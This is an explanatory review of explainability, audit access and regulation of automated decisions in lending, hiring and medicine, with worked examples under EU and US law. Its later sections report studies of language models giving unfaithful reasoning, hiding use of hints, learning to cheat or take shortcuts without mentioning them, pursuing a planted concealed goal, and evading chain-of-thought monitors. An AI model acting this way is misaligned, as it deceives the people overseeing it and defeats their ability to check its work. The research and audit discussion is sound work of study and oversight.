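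A model can test well and still have learned a dangerous pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals gave them especially intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have put them in danger. The pattern would have improved the model's score in a test on similar records, but the researchers could see the problem because they used an interpretable model. A clinical trial might also have exposed it, but only by putting patients at risk.

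This example supports interpretable models and explanations aimed at developers more than it supports giving clinicians heatmaps, so it is largely compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' position.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman replied more broadly in *Machine learning in medicine: should the pursuit of enhanced interpretability be abandoned?* (2022). They argued that models which take over decisions from clinicians raise liability questions that drugs do not, and that explainable models make bias easier to find. Their liability argument is strongest when a clinician has to justify following or overriding a result. Experiments have given mixed results on the separate question of whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

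The clinician may also have information that the model lacks. If a patient had surgery last week, the doctor needs to know whether the software took this into account. For this, a list of the data the software used, with missing items marked, would be enough, and it is easier to understand and check than a post-hoc explanation of how the model weighed the data. The FDA already recommends such a list for software that developers want to keep outside device law.

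Validation is less useful when a hospital must choose between patients. Tests could show that the intensive care system predicts lengths of stay accurately, but not that the hospital was right to move one patient rather than another. To contest that choice, the patient who was moved would need to know how the coordinator used the prediction and what else the coordinator considered.

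## What do auditors and regulators need beyond an explanation of one decision?

Auditors and regulators need to know how a system treats everyone it assesses, which the reasons for one decision cannot show. They need results for large numbers of people, the data and design choices behind the system, and a way to run their own tests. EU law gives public authorities much of this access, although developers of hiring and credit systems do not have to prepare the main documents until December 2027. Auditors hired by a company mostly depend on what that company agrees to show them.

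### True reasons and an unequal pattern

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a lender whose model does not use sex as an input. The model rejects applicants who have unpaid debts or less than 24 months of continuous full-time work, and the lender tells each rejected applicant which reason applied.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused for unpaid debts | 100 | 100 |
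| Refused for too little full-time work | 300 | 50 |
| Refusal rate | 40% | 15% |

All 550 reasons are true. A counterfactual explanation would also be true, because each of the 300 women would have got the loan with 24 months of full-time work. But full-time work is a *proxy* for sex, meaning a variable that carries information about a characteristic the model does not use directly. More women than men work part-time, so the requirement excludes more women.

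No applicant can discover this from her own letter, and all the letters together would not reveal it either. If 6,000 women and 1,000 men had applied, the same 300 letters to women and 50 to men would mean that the requirement excluded 5% of each group. An inspector therefore needs records of all applicants, including those the lender accepted, and needs to know their sex.

Unequal refusal rates don't prove that the requirement is unjustified, since people with little full-time work might miss more payments. The inspector can check this against loans the lender made before it introduced the requirement. Suppose 12% of borrowers without work defaulted on those loans, compared with 4% of part-time workers and 4% of borrowers with long full-time records. The developer had put part-time workers in the same category as people without work, although only people without work were more likely to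 default.

Of the applicants refused for too little full-time work, 250 women and 20 men had steady part-time jobs. If the lender counted those jobs, it would refuse 150 women (15%) and 130 men (13%), and the borrowers it added would be no riskier than the ones it already accepts.

Whether the original requirement was unlawful depends on the country. EU law prohibits unjustified indirect sex discrimination in services such as lending. In the United States, since July 2026 the unequal effect alone has not been enough to breach the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

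Inspectors may also lack data on who belongs to which group. Lenders usually know applicants' sex but not their ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council eased this restriction in July 2026. Article 4a of the AI Act now lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they follow strict safeguards. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so an inspector may be unable to repeat the analysis later.

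### Internal, contracted and public auditors

Internal auditors work for the company whose system they examine. They can often see everything, but their employer decides what to do with their findings. Outside auditors work under contract, and the company that pays them usually sets the limits of their access. Public inspectors, such as data protection authorities and bank examiners, have the legal power to demand information.

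Notified bodies combine features of the last two. The provider pays them, but a national authority has to approve them, and the provider cannot sell certain products without their certificate.

Under the AI Act, providers of credit and hiring systems assess their own compliance before sale, without a notified body (*Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Under *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the same source, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process matches that documentation.

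Some biometric systems and many medical devices do need review by a notified body, which is an outside organisation. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It can also demand the data sets and, if nothing else is enough, the trained model with its parameters. A face-recognition system may therefore get a closer outside inspection before sale than a system that decides who gets a loan.

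### What the AI Act gives inspectors

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Much of it is a global explanation for specialists, covering the general logic of the system, what the developer designed it to optimise, how much each parameter matters, and the assumptions behind the main design choices, including assumptions about groups of people. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports, accuracy figures for specific groups, and the metrics it used to look for discriminatory effects. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

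The lending example shows which source would answer which of an inspector's questions:

| Question | Where the inspector can look |
|---|---|
| Why did the developer exclude part-time work? | Technical documentation |
| Did the developer's tests find a difference between women and men? | Technical documentation |
| Who was in the training data? | Data sets |
| How many women did this lender refuse? | Lender's own records |
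| Does the software do what the documentation describes? | Tests and, on conditions, source code |

Auditors and regulators cannot answer the fourth question from the provider's documents, because the provider wrote them before this lender's customers applied. The system's logs may not contain the answer either, because the European Commission's *Article 12* does not require a credit system to log each applicant's result or sex.

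Documents can also be out of date. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on EU data protection and AI, describes a hypothetical hospital that changes the model in a diagnostic tool without updating the documentation. A regulator relying on the old documentation might order safeguards that make no sense for the new model.

Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce the Act, can compare the documents with the system. For a bank's credit model, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The provider may have to give the authorities remote access to the documentation and development data through a programming interface. They can obtain the source code only by making a reasoned request, after they have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient, according to the European Commission's text of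 Article 74.

Article 74 has formally applied since August 2026, but the postponement and the exemption for older systems mean that providers do not yet have to produce the documentation or logs. An authority that investigates a credit model in December 2026 will find its powers under the GDPR and financial law more useful.

### New powers for the AI Office

The July 2026 amendment strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 75a(6), the office can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" its AI systems and to keep the documents needed to assess compliance. During inspections, its officials can question staff about the facts and record their answers. The office can also appoint independent experts and auditors. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation, the office can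 fine it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

These explanations can be as long and technical as the AI Office needs, because Article 75a does not require them to be concise or easy for a layperson to follow. The article does not define "access", so it is unclear whether the office could demand to inspect a model's parameters.

The AI Office can use these powers only over certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. For example, it could investigate a hiring tool that a model developer builds on its own model. National authorities would normally remain responsible for a hiring tool that a separate firm builds on the same model, and for a bank's own credit system.

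The amendment also changed Article 77, which gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, access to documents created or maintained under the Act. They can obtain these documents "in accessible language and machine-readable format" if they need them for their work. Under the original text, they could request the documents directly, but only for Annex III systems, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* shows. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary.

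Accessible language would make the technical file easier for an equality body investigating the lender to read, but it would not supply missing refusal rates. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of a high-risk system.

### What data protection authorities can demand

Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand information from a company, whatever technology it uses and even if a person makes the final decision. They can also carry out audits and enter the company's premises. An authority could therefore demand the lender's full records of applicants, including those it accepted.

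The GDPR does not require an authority to exhaust other tests before it asks for source code, but the authority must need the code for its data protection work. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that the authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave.

### How US bank supervisors treat models

US bank supervisors have long advised banks to have independent staff or outside experts check their models. The three federal agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011, on 17 April 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they also withdrew examination guidance on credit scoring from 1997. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

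The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that people with enough expertise, independence and influence should examine a model critically and be able to get it changed. They should assess its design and compare its predictions with what happened. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures", but doesn't explain how to tell whether those measures are faithful. Internal auditors should judge whether the bank does this work well, rather than repeat it.

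Banks remain responsible for models they buy, even if the seller withholds the code, data or method. The guidance advises banks to learn how such a model works, what data the seller used to develop it and how it performs.

A bank could follow all this advice and still miss the problem with part-time workers. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and the borrowers the bank accepts repay well. The bank can learn little about the people it refused by comparing predictions with outcomes, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

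The guidance is also limited in scope and force. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative and agentic AI, and states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices, and their legal power to examine a bank's records does not depend on the guidance. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comment on how banks manage AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

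### New York City audits results without explaining them

Local Law 144 of New York City, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps employers choose candidates or replaces their judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often:

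impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If the lender's figures were hiring results, the tool would have selected 60% of women and 85% of men, so the impact ratio for women would be 0.60 ÷ 0.85 = 0.71. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median.

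An audit like this would detect the pattern that the 550 letters did not show. But it would not identify full-time work as the cause, or test whether full-time work predicts good job performance. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.71 and keep using the tool.

Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to be covered. An employer that decides its software is not covered does not have to publish anything.

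Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. The interviews also suggested that the narrow definition of the tools let many companies treat their products as exempt.

The city has done little to find violations itself. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The difference suggests that publication rules achieve little unless an authority checks whether employers follow them.

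### Are queries enough for an audit?

An auditor with *black-box access* can submit inputs to a system and see its outputs, but cannot look inside. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this is too little for a rigorous audit. They gave several reasons:

- A system can receive far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so auditors may miss rare failures.
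- Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately, for example a filter that hides a model's worst outputs.
- A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its results in a biased way. Developers who know the tests can also adjust the outputs for those cases alone.
- Explanations based only on queries often mistake which inputs caused a result, and a company can manipulate some of them.
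- Queries may reveal a fault without showing how to correct it.

*White-box access* lets the auditor examine and modify the model itself, including its parameters and internal signals. The auditor can then calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, or train the model further to find out whether it has hidden abilities.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit of internal access with a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect examples and look for differences. An auditor with access to its internal signals can test whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, this is stronger evidence than query results that the chatbot will not treat the two groups differently. If they do, the auditor still has to find out whether the chatbot uses the information.

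Casper and colleagues also recommend *outside-the-box access*, or access to information about how the developer built and tested the system and how people use it. This can include code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Such material helps auditors to decide what to test and to trace a fault to its source. If auditors learn that an unrepresentative group labelled the training data, for instance, they know to look for that group's biases in the model.

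*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for queries. Auditors can use them on any kind of model, and the results show how the system behaves, whereas documents may describe it wrongly. The paper regards black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. But query results are reliable only if the auditor tests the same version that the company uses on real applicants.

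How much access an auditor needs depends on the system. In the lending example, an auditor could soon discover the 24-month requirement by submitting the same application with different employment histories. White-box access would add little to this. To find out whether the requirement was justified, the auditor would need the applicants' records, the repayment data and the developer's reasons for excluding part-time work. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence for white-box access concerns image and language models, whose rules are far harder to discover from outside.

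### Can auditors keep the developer's secrets?

Developers object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself, which others could misuse. Casper and colleagues agree that the risk is real and propose technical, physical and legal protections. A developer could let auditors test the model through a programming interface without letting them copy its parameters, or give them a mock version on which to prepare their tests. It could have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could bind auditors to secrecy, as they already do in finance.

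Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them. But they acknowledge that, under their proposals, some test results could let an auditor reconstruct a model's parameters, so someone would have to settle disputes over particular requests. They are also uncertain whether developers could make outside auditors keep secrets as reliably as their own staff do without further legal rules.

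These protections answer the objection better for public inspectors than for contracted auditors, since public inspectors already have legal duties of secrecy. A developer may still refuse because a thorough audit could find faults that damage its reputation or lead to legal claims.

The AI Act partly accepts the developers' position. In 2021, while the Act was still a draft, Google told EU legislators that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than examining its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The final Act gives authorities access to source code only as a last resort, but it also gives them documents and data that they couldn't get from queries alone.

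### What has changed since 2024

The EU and the US have moved in opposite directions on AI regulation since Casper and colleagues wrote. The EU adopted the AI Act and then strengthened the AI Office, while President Trump revoked the US executive order that required some developers to share test results with the government.

Marks and colleagues tested the effect of access more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and had four teams investigate it without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the goal, while the team that could only query the model failed. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team lacked the additional access, and the comparison does not separate the value of the internals from that of the training data.

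A larger test, *AuditBench* (2026), gave a different result. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them using various tools. Tools for inspecting the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated varied queries. So for language models, there is currently a stronger case for giving auditors training data and documents than for expecting inspection of a model's internals to reveal more than good queries would.

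## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation of it, but no test yet proves that an explanation is faithful, and one that passes a test can still mislead its reader. Researchers mainly check whether a simple copy of the model gives the same results, whether removing the inputs that supposedly caused a result changes it, and whether an explanation method gives the right answer on models they already understand.

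An explanation usually can't be checked directly against a complex model's true reasons, because nobody has a list of them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations, sorts the measures into 41 groups and finds no agreed standard. It also warns against judging explanations by eye. If a heatmap highlights an odd spot on an X-ray, either the model or the heatmap may be at fault. If it highlights the expected spot, the model may still be at fault and the heatmap may be failing to show it.

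### Agreement with a stand-in model

LIME and similar methods explain a complex model through a simpler one, here called a *stand-in model*. An obvious check is how often the two models agree:

agreement = cases in which both models give the same result ÷ all cases tested

A high rate of agreement can be worthless. Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants and the stand-in approves everyone. The two models agree on 90% of applicants, but the stand-in is wrong about everyone who is owed a reason. A lender that uses this measure should therefore report agreement on refusals separately, which here is 0%.

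For models that produce scores, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure how far LIME's stand-in is from the real model:

error = average of (stand-in's score − model's score)²

The average covers made-up cases close to the applicant's, and an error of zero means a perfect match. But even when the error is small, the stand-in can reach a different decision from the model. Suppose the pass mark is 0.50, the model scores an applicant at 0.49 and the stand-in scores her at 0.51. The squared difference is only 0.0004, but the model refuses her and the stand-in would have approved her.

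Two models can also reach the same results for different reasons. If most people with low incomes have small account balances, one model can rely on income and the other on the balance. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained two types of model on diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations even for a patient on whom they agreed.

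Judging faithfulness is a problem for outside auditors who cannot query a system freely and instead build a copy from its past results. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the explanations auditors get this way can change with the type of copy they build.

### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

Testers can also work on the model itself. They hide some of the inputs and see what happens to the result. If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, two things should follow:

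- *Sufficiency*: the model gives much the same result from the named inputs alone.
- *Comprehensiveness*: the result changes a lot when the named inputs are missing.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, calculate both from p, the model's confidence in its original result:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p with all inputs − p with only the named inputs)

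comprehensiveness = max(0, p with all inputs − p without the named inputs)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that it should refuse an applicant. Its confidence is 85% when given only the named inputs and 30% when given only the other inputs. Sufficiency is then 0.95 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. Namazov and colleagues also adjust both scores for the model's confidence on a blank input. If that confidence is 20%, the adjusted scores are 0.93 and 0.86.

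Hiding words in a text is simple, but removing the income from a loan application makes it unlike a normal application. If the training data included no such applications, the model's output reveals little about how it treats real applicants. Developers can instead retrain the model without the input, but then they are testing a different model.

Namazov and colleagues applied the test to a language model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. They used two methods to identify the passages behind each prediction. The passages scored well for faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give. The expert review covered only ten cases, and it does not count against the methods, because if the model relies on the wrong passages, a faithful explanation should look wrong to a lawyer.

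### When two conditions work together

Attributions and removal tests can also give different answers even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a model refuses applicants only if they have unpaid debts *and* have worked for less than 24 months. One applicant meets both conditions, and the lender compares her with someone who meets neither.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula that SHAP uses for the share of input j:

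Φ_j = sum over all groups J of the other inputs: [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, |J| is the number of inputs in group J, and v(J) is the model's average result when only the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison group. With two inputs, both weights are ½. If 1 stands for refusal and 0 for approval, the share of her debts is:

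Φ_debts = ½ × (debts alone − neither) + ½ × (both − short work history alone)

Φ_debts = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

Her short work history also gets ½. But the model would approve her if she paid her debts or if she had worked for longer, so either change alone would reverse the whole decision.

Now suppose that another model refuses anyone who meets *either* condition. The shares are the same, but the practical consequences are not:

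| | Model refuses only if both conditions hold | Model refuses if either condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unpaid debts | ½ | ½ |
| Share of short work history | ½ | ½ |
| She pays her debts | Approved | Refused |
| She has worked for longer | Approved | Refused |
| Both change | Approved | Approved |

An applicant who receives only the shares cannot tell whether paying her debts would help. Removing one input at a time would distinguish the two models, but it would suggest that neither condition matters in the second. The tester therefore has to remove inputs in combination, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations.

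In this example, a sentence would be a better explanation than the numbers: "We refuse applicants who have unpaid debts and have worked for less than 24 months." It is short and describes exactly what the model does. For a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, nobody can write a sentence that is both short and exact.

### Testing methods on models with known workings

When researchers have no true answer to check an explanation against, they can build a model, or the data behind it, so that they know which inputs matter. Adebayo and colleagues did this by planting shortcuts in image models. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods partly on artificial data and finds that no method is best throughout. It warns that developers who choose a method by its reputation may get plausible but inaccurate reasons.

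Rawal and colleagues built one case in which an input helped predict a model's behaviour and another in which it did not. Their own method, Rule of Thumb, classified the input correctly in both cases, but the two methods they compared it with, SHAP and LIME, did not. Since they were promoting a new method and designed the cases themselves, others need to confirm the result.

Their paper also gives an example of two methods contradicting each other. A model gave a 30-year-old patient a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Her age lowered the prediction according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP. Rule of Thumb measures how learning someone's age should change a guess about the model's output. SHAP measures how the output changes on average when the age itself changes. Both answers can be right because knowing that a patient is 30 also gives clues about her test results. Nobody can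 test the statement "your age counted against you" until the developer specifies which of these it means.

An explanation method that works on a test model can still fail on a lender's own model, which may have far more inputs and stronger links between them.

### How often do methods disagree?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

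The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. One of their measures is the overlap between the top reasons in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of top reasons in common ÷ number of top reasons in each explanation

If two methods each name four reasons and share two of them, their agreement is 0.5. Stricter measures also require the shared reasons to have the same rank or direction. The methods disagreed more on German loan data with 20 inputs than on criminal justice data with seven. They tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about simpler models.

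Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. But a lender has to send the applicant one list of reasons, and these findings suggest that the list may depend on a data scientist's habits.

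### Can a company choose its explanation?

A company can also influence the list on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed that a developer can build a biased model whose explanations look innocent. LIME and SHAP both query the model with made-up cases, which often look different from real ones. A model can therefore discriminate against real applicants but behave harmlessly on the made-up cases, and the explanation will reflect the harmless behaviour.

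Bordt and colleagues argued that a company can influence the reasons it gives without cheating. It can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison data, and each choice can change the reasons. Using German loan data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one model also worked for another model that had reached the same decision.

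The comparison data also matter in the example with two conditions. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who has unpaid debts too, SHAP assigns the whole refusal to her short work history, even though the model and the decision stay the same.

Bordt and colleagues concluded that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so an outsider cannot prove that the company picked the wrong one. This is too strong for simple rules. "Refuse if both conditions hold" is a complete and true account, and it becomes ambiguous only when someone reduces it to one number per input. But their conclusion is convincing for models whose rules are too long to write out, and companies are most likely to need post-hoc methods for those models.

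They advise inspectors who can query a model to ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination. But a regulator that has to decide whether a lender's refusal letters gave accurate reasons must examine the explanations too.

### Tests on credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested whether such tools are good enough for US refusal notices. Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study jointly. They trained models on real US credit records and used each tool, whether a commercial product or free software, to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each of 3,000 refusals.

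The researchers did not know the true reasons, so they used two indirect tests:

- They looked for applicants who resembled the refused person on the four inputs, and checked whether the model refused them too.
- They improved the four inputs and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell more than it did when they improved randomly chosen or closely related inputs.

Some tools did well on both tests, even with complex models, while others did no better than choosing inputs at random. The best tools all used SHAP and selected the inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of direction, worked on simple models but did poorly on complex ones. Ignoring direction is a mistake in a refusal notice because the largest value may belong to an input that helped the applicant.

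The good tools often named somewhat different inputs for the same person. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, a complex model may treat mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as three separate inputs, and two tools may each pick a different one. A lender could avoid this disagreement by giving "late mortgage payments" as the reason, which is still specific enough to be useful.

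Even with the best tools, changing a few inputs to a complex model was often not enough to reverse a refusal, because each input has only a small effect. The study did not test how lenders turn the inputs into the wording of a notice, a step that can make a true reason vague or false. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), which summarizes the findings, concludes that no tool was best for every legal task.

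Doing better than random choice is a useful minimum standard, though it does not prove that a tool found the most important inputs. A lender whose tool fails this test can hardly claim to give accurate principal reasons, and the test requires only the lender's own model and data.

### What does a true explanation reveal?

An explanation can be completely faithful and still be uninformative. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that only repeats the model's output. An applicant who already knows that she scored 0.35 learns nothing from being told that she was refused because she scored 0.35.

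They turned this idea into a formal test in a paper last revised in November 2026. An applicant who knows her own result can imagine many models that would have produced it. An explanation is *informative* if it rules out some of the ways those models could treat other cases.

Common methods fail this test if the reader can assume nothing about the model's complexity. A decision tree with enough branches can produce any given set of SHAP values for one applicant and still treat any list of other applicants in any way. The reader therefore can't tell from her SHAP values how the model would treat those people, or how it would treat her if her circumstances changed. A counterfactual also fails unless the method guarantees that it is the *nearest* case with a different result. With that guarantee, the reader knows that any smaller change would have left the decision the same.

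The results are much better for simple models. SHAP values and counterfactuals both become informative if the reader knows that a tree has a limited number of levels.

These proofs concern the worst case. Real lending models have limited complexity, and developers usually know the limits, but applicants do not. The researchers suggest adding information about how stable the model or the explanation is. For instance, when a bank tells an applicant that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough, it could add, if it has checked, that every balance between $14,000 and $30,000 would have led to the same result.

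### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Someone who contests a refusal needs more than a faithful explanation, because a model's decision about her can follow its rules exactly and still be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examined whether LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors can reveal such errors. Anchors is a method that looks for a rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same result.

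Suppose LIME indicates that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a *larger* loan. If she is right to think that a larger loan shouldn't help, and LIME's stand-in for the model is accurate enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near her case. But the error may affect only people slightly different from her, and her own refusal may be correct. The paper proves that the other two methods have the same limit. It discusses Shapley values only briefly, and describes one version as even less suitable because it relies heavily on cases far from the applicant's.

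They found three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

- **Equally good models disagree about the person.** Suppose a lender trains 100 models that perform equally well, and 60 refuse her while 40 approve her. Whichever decision her data justify, at least 40 of the models are wrong.
- **The data are wrong.** The lender recorded the wrong income, and the model approves her when someone enters the right one.
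- **Other facts outweigh the model's result.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce earlier drafts of the essay.

The first kind comes with a formula:

minimum chance of error = the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

In the example this is 40%, provided the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the other 99. That is a strong argument for reviewing the decision, though it does not show that the applicant would repay the loan. She cannot produce this evidence herself, because only the lender can train the other models.

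*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also expresses doubt that counterfactuals give people enough grounds to demand a reversal. It proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same. The applicant with debts and a short work history could then enter her application without the debts and see whether the model approves it.

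Such access would also let people check a lender's explanation themselves, a right the Court of Justice did not clearly give them. A few queries could expose a false counterfactual. They would be less useful for detecting a false list of principal reasons, because changing one or two inputs may not reverse a complex model's decision even if the list is true.

### When a language model states its own reasons

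A language model's explanation of its own result is another output of the model, and it may leave out what actually produced the result, even if it is worded plainly enough to give to a candidate or patient. Researchers test for such omissions by changing one detail in the input. If the result changes but the explanation never mentions that detail, the explanation is incomplete.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether models explain their answers faithfully. They showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

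Later models write long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can have the same fault. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models were released in early 2025.

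Two other studies from 2025 are closer to the decisions that the law covers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues edited individual facts in questions to measure how each affected the models' answers, then compared those effects with the reasons the models gave. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some medical answers came with misleading claims about which evidence had mattered. Karvonen and Marks tested language models on hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When given realistic job descriptions, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%, but their written reasoning gave no sign of this.

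Written reasoning is more reliable when the model cannot do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing if the task required several written steps. A model can probably score a CV without writing anything down, so this finding gives a job candidate little reason to trust the model's written reasoning.

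Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not show that the model was taking fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. They deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without writing about it.

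Similarly, if the developer of a hiring tool trains its model not to give a career gap as a reason for a low score, the model may stop mentioning gaps but still mark people down for them. Rescoring the CVs without the gaps would reveal this, whatever reasons the model writes.

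## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Explanations tend to make people feel better informed and more fairly treated. Whether they help people catch a wrong result is much less certain, and there is hardly any evidence that an explanation by itself helps someone overturn a decision. Most experiments on affected people measure their opinions, while the laws mainly concern what people can do with the information.

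### Four ways an explanation can help

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of unpaid debts. This could help her in four ways:

- She *feels informed*, because the reason is clear and the procedure seems fair.
- She can *predict the system*, so she knows whether it would approve her if she paid the debts.
- She can *spot an error*, such as debts that belong to someone with the same name.
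- She can *contest the decision with success* and get the lender to reverse it.

She may understand the reason and still wrongly think that paying the debts is enough. She may also know that the debts are not hers but be unable to prove it.

| Outcome | How researchers can test it | Rules that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ask people whether the explanation is clear, useful or fair | None as an end in itself |
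| Predicting the system | Have people predict the result for a new case | US credit notices, in part |
| Spotting errors | Include wrong results and count how many people reject them | AI Act, Article 14 (staff); FDA condition on independent review (clinicians); US credit notices |
| Contesting with success | Follow real challenges to their outcome | GDPR, Article 15; Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8); AI Act, Article 86 |

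US credit notices appear twice because they are meant to help applicants both improve their credit and get mistakes corrected. Congress also expected the notices to have a "valuable educational benefit", according to a passage quoted in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019).

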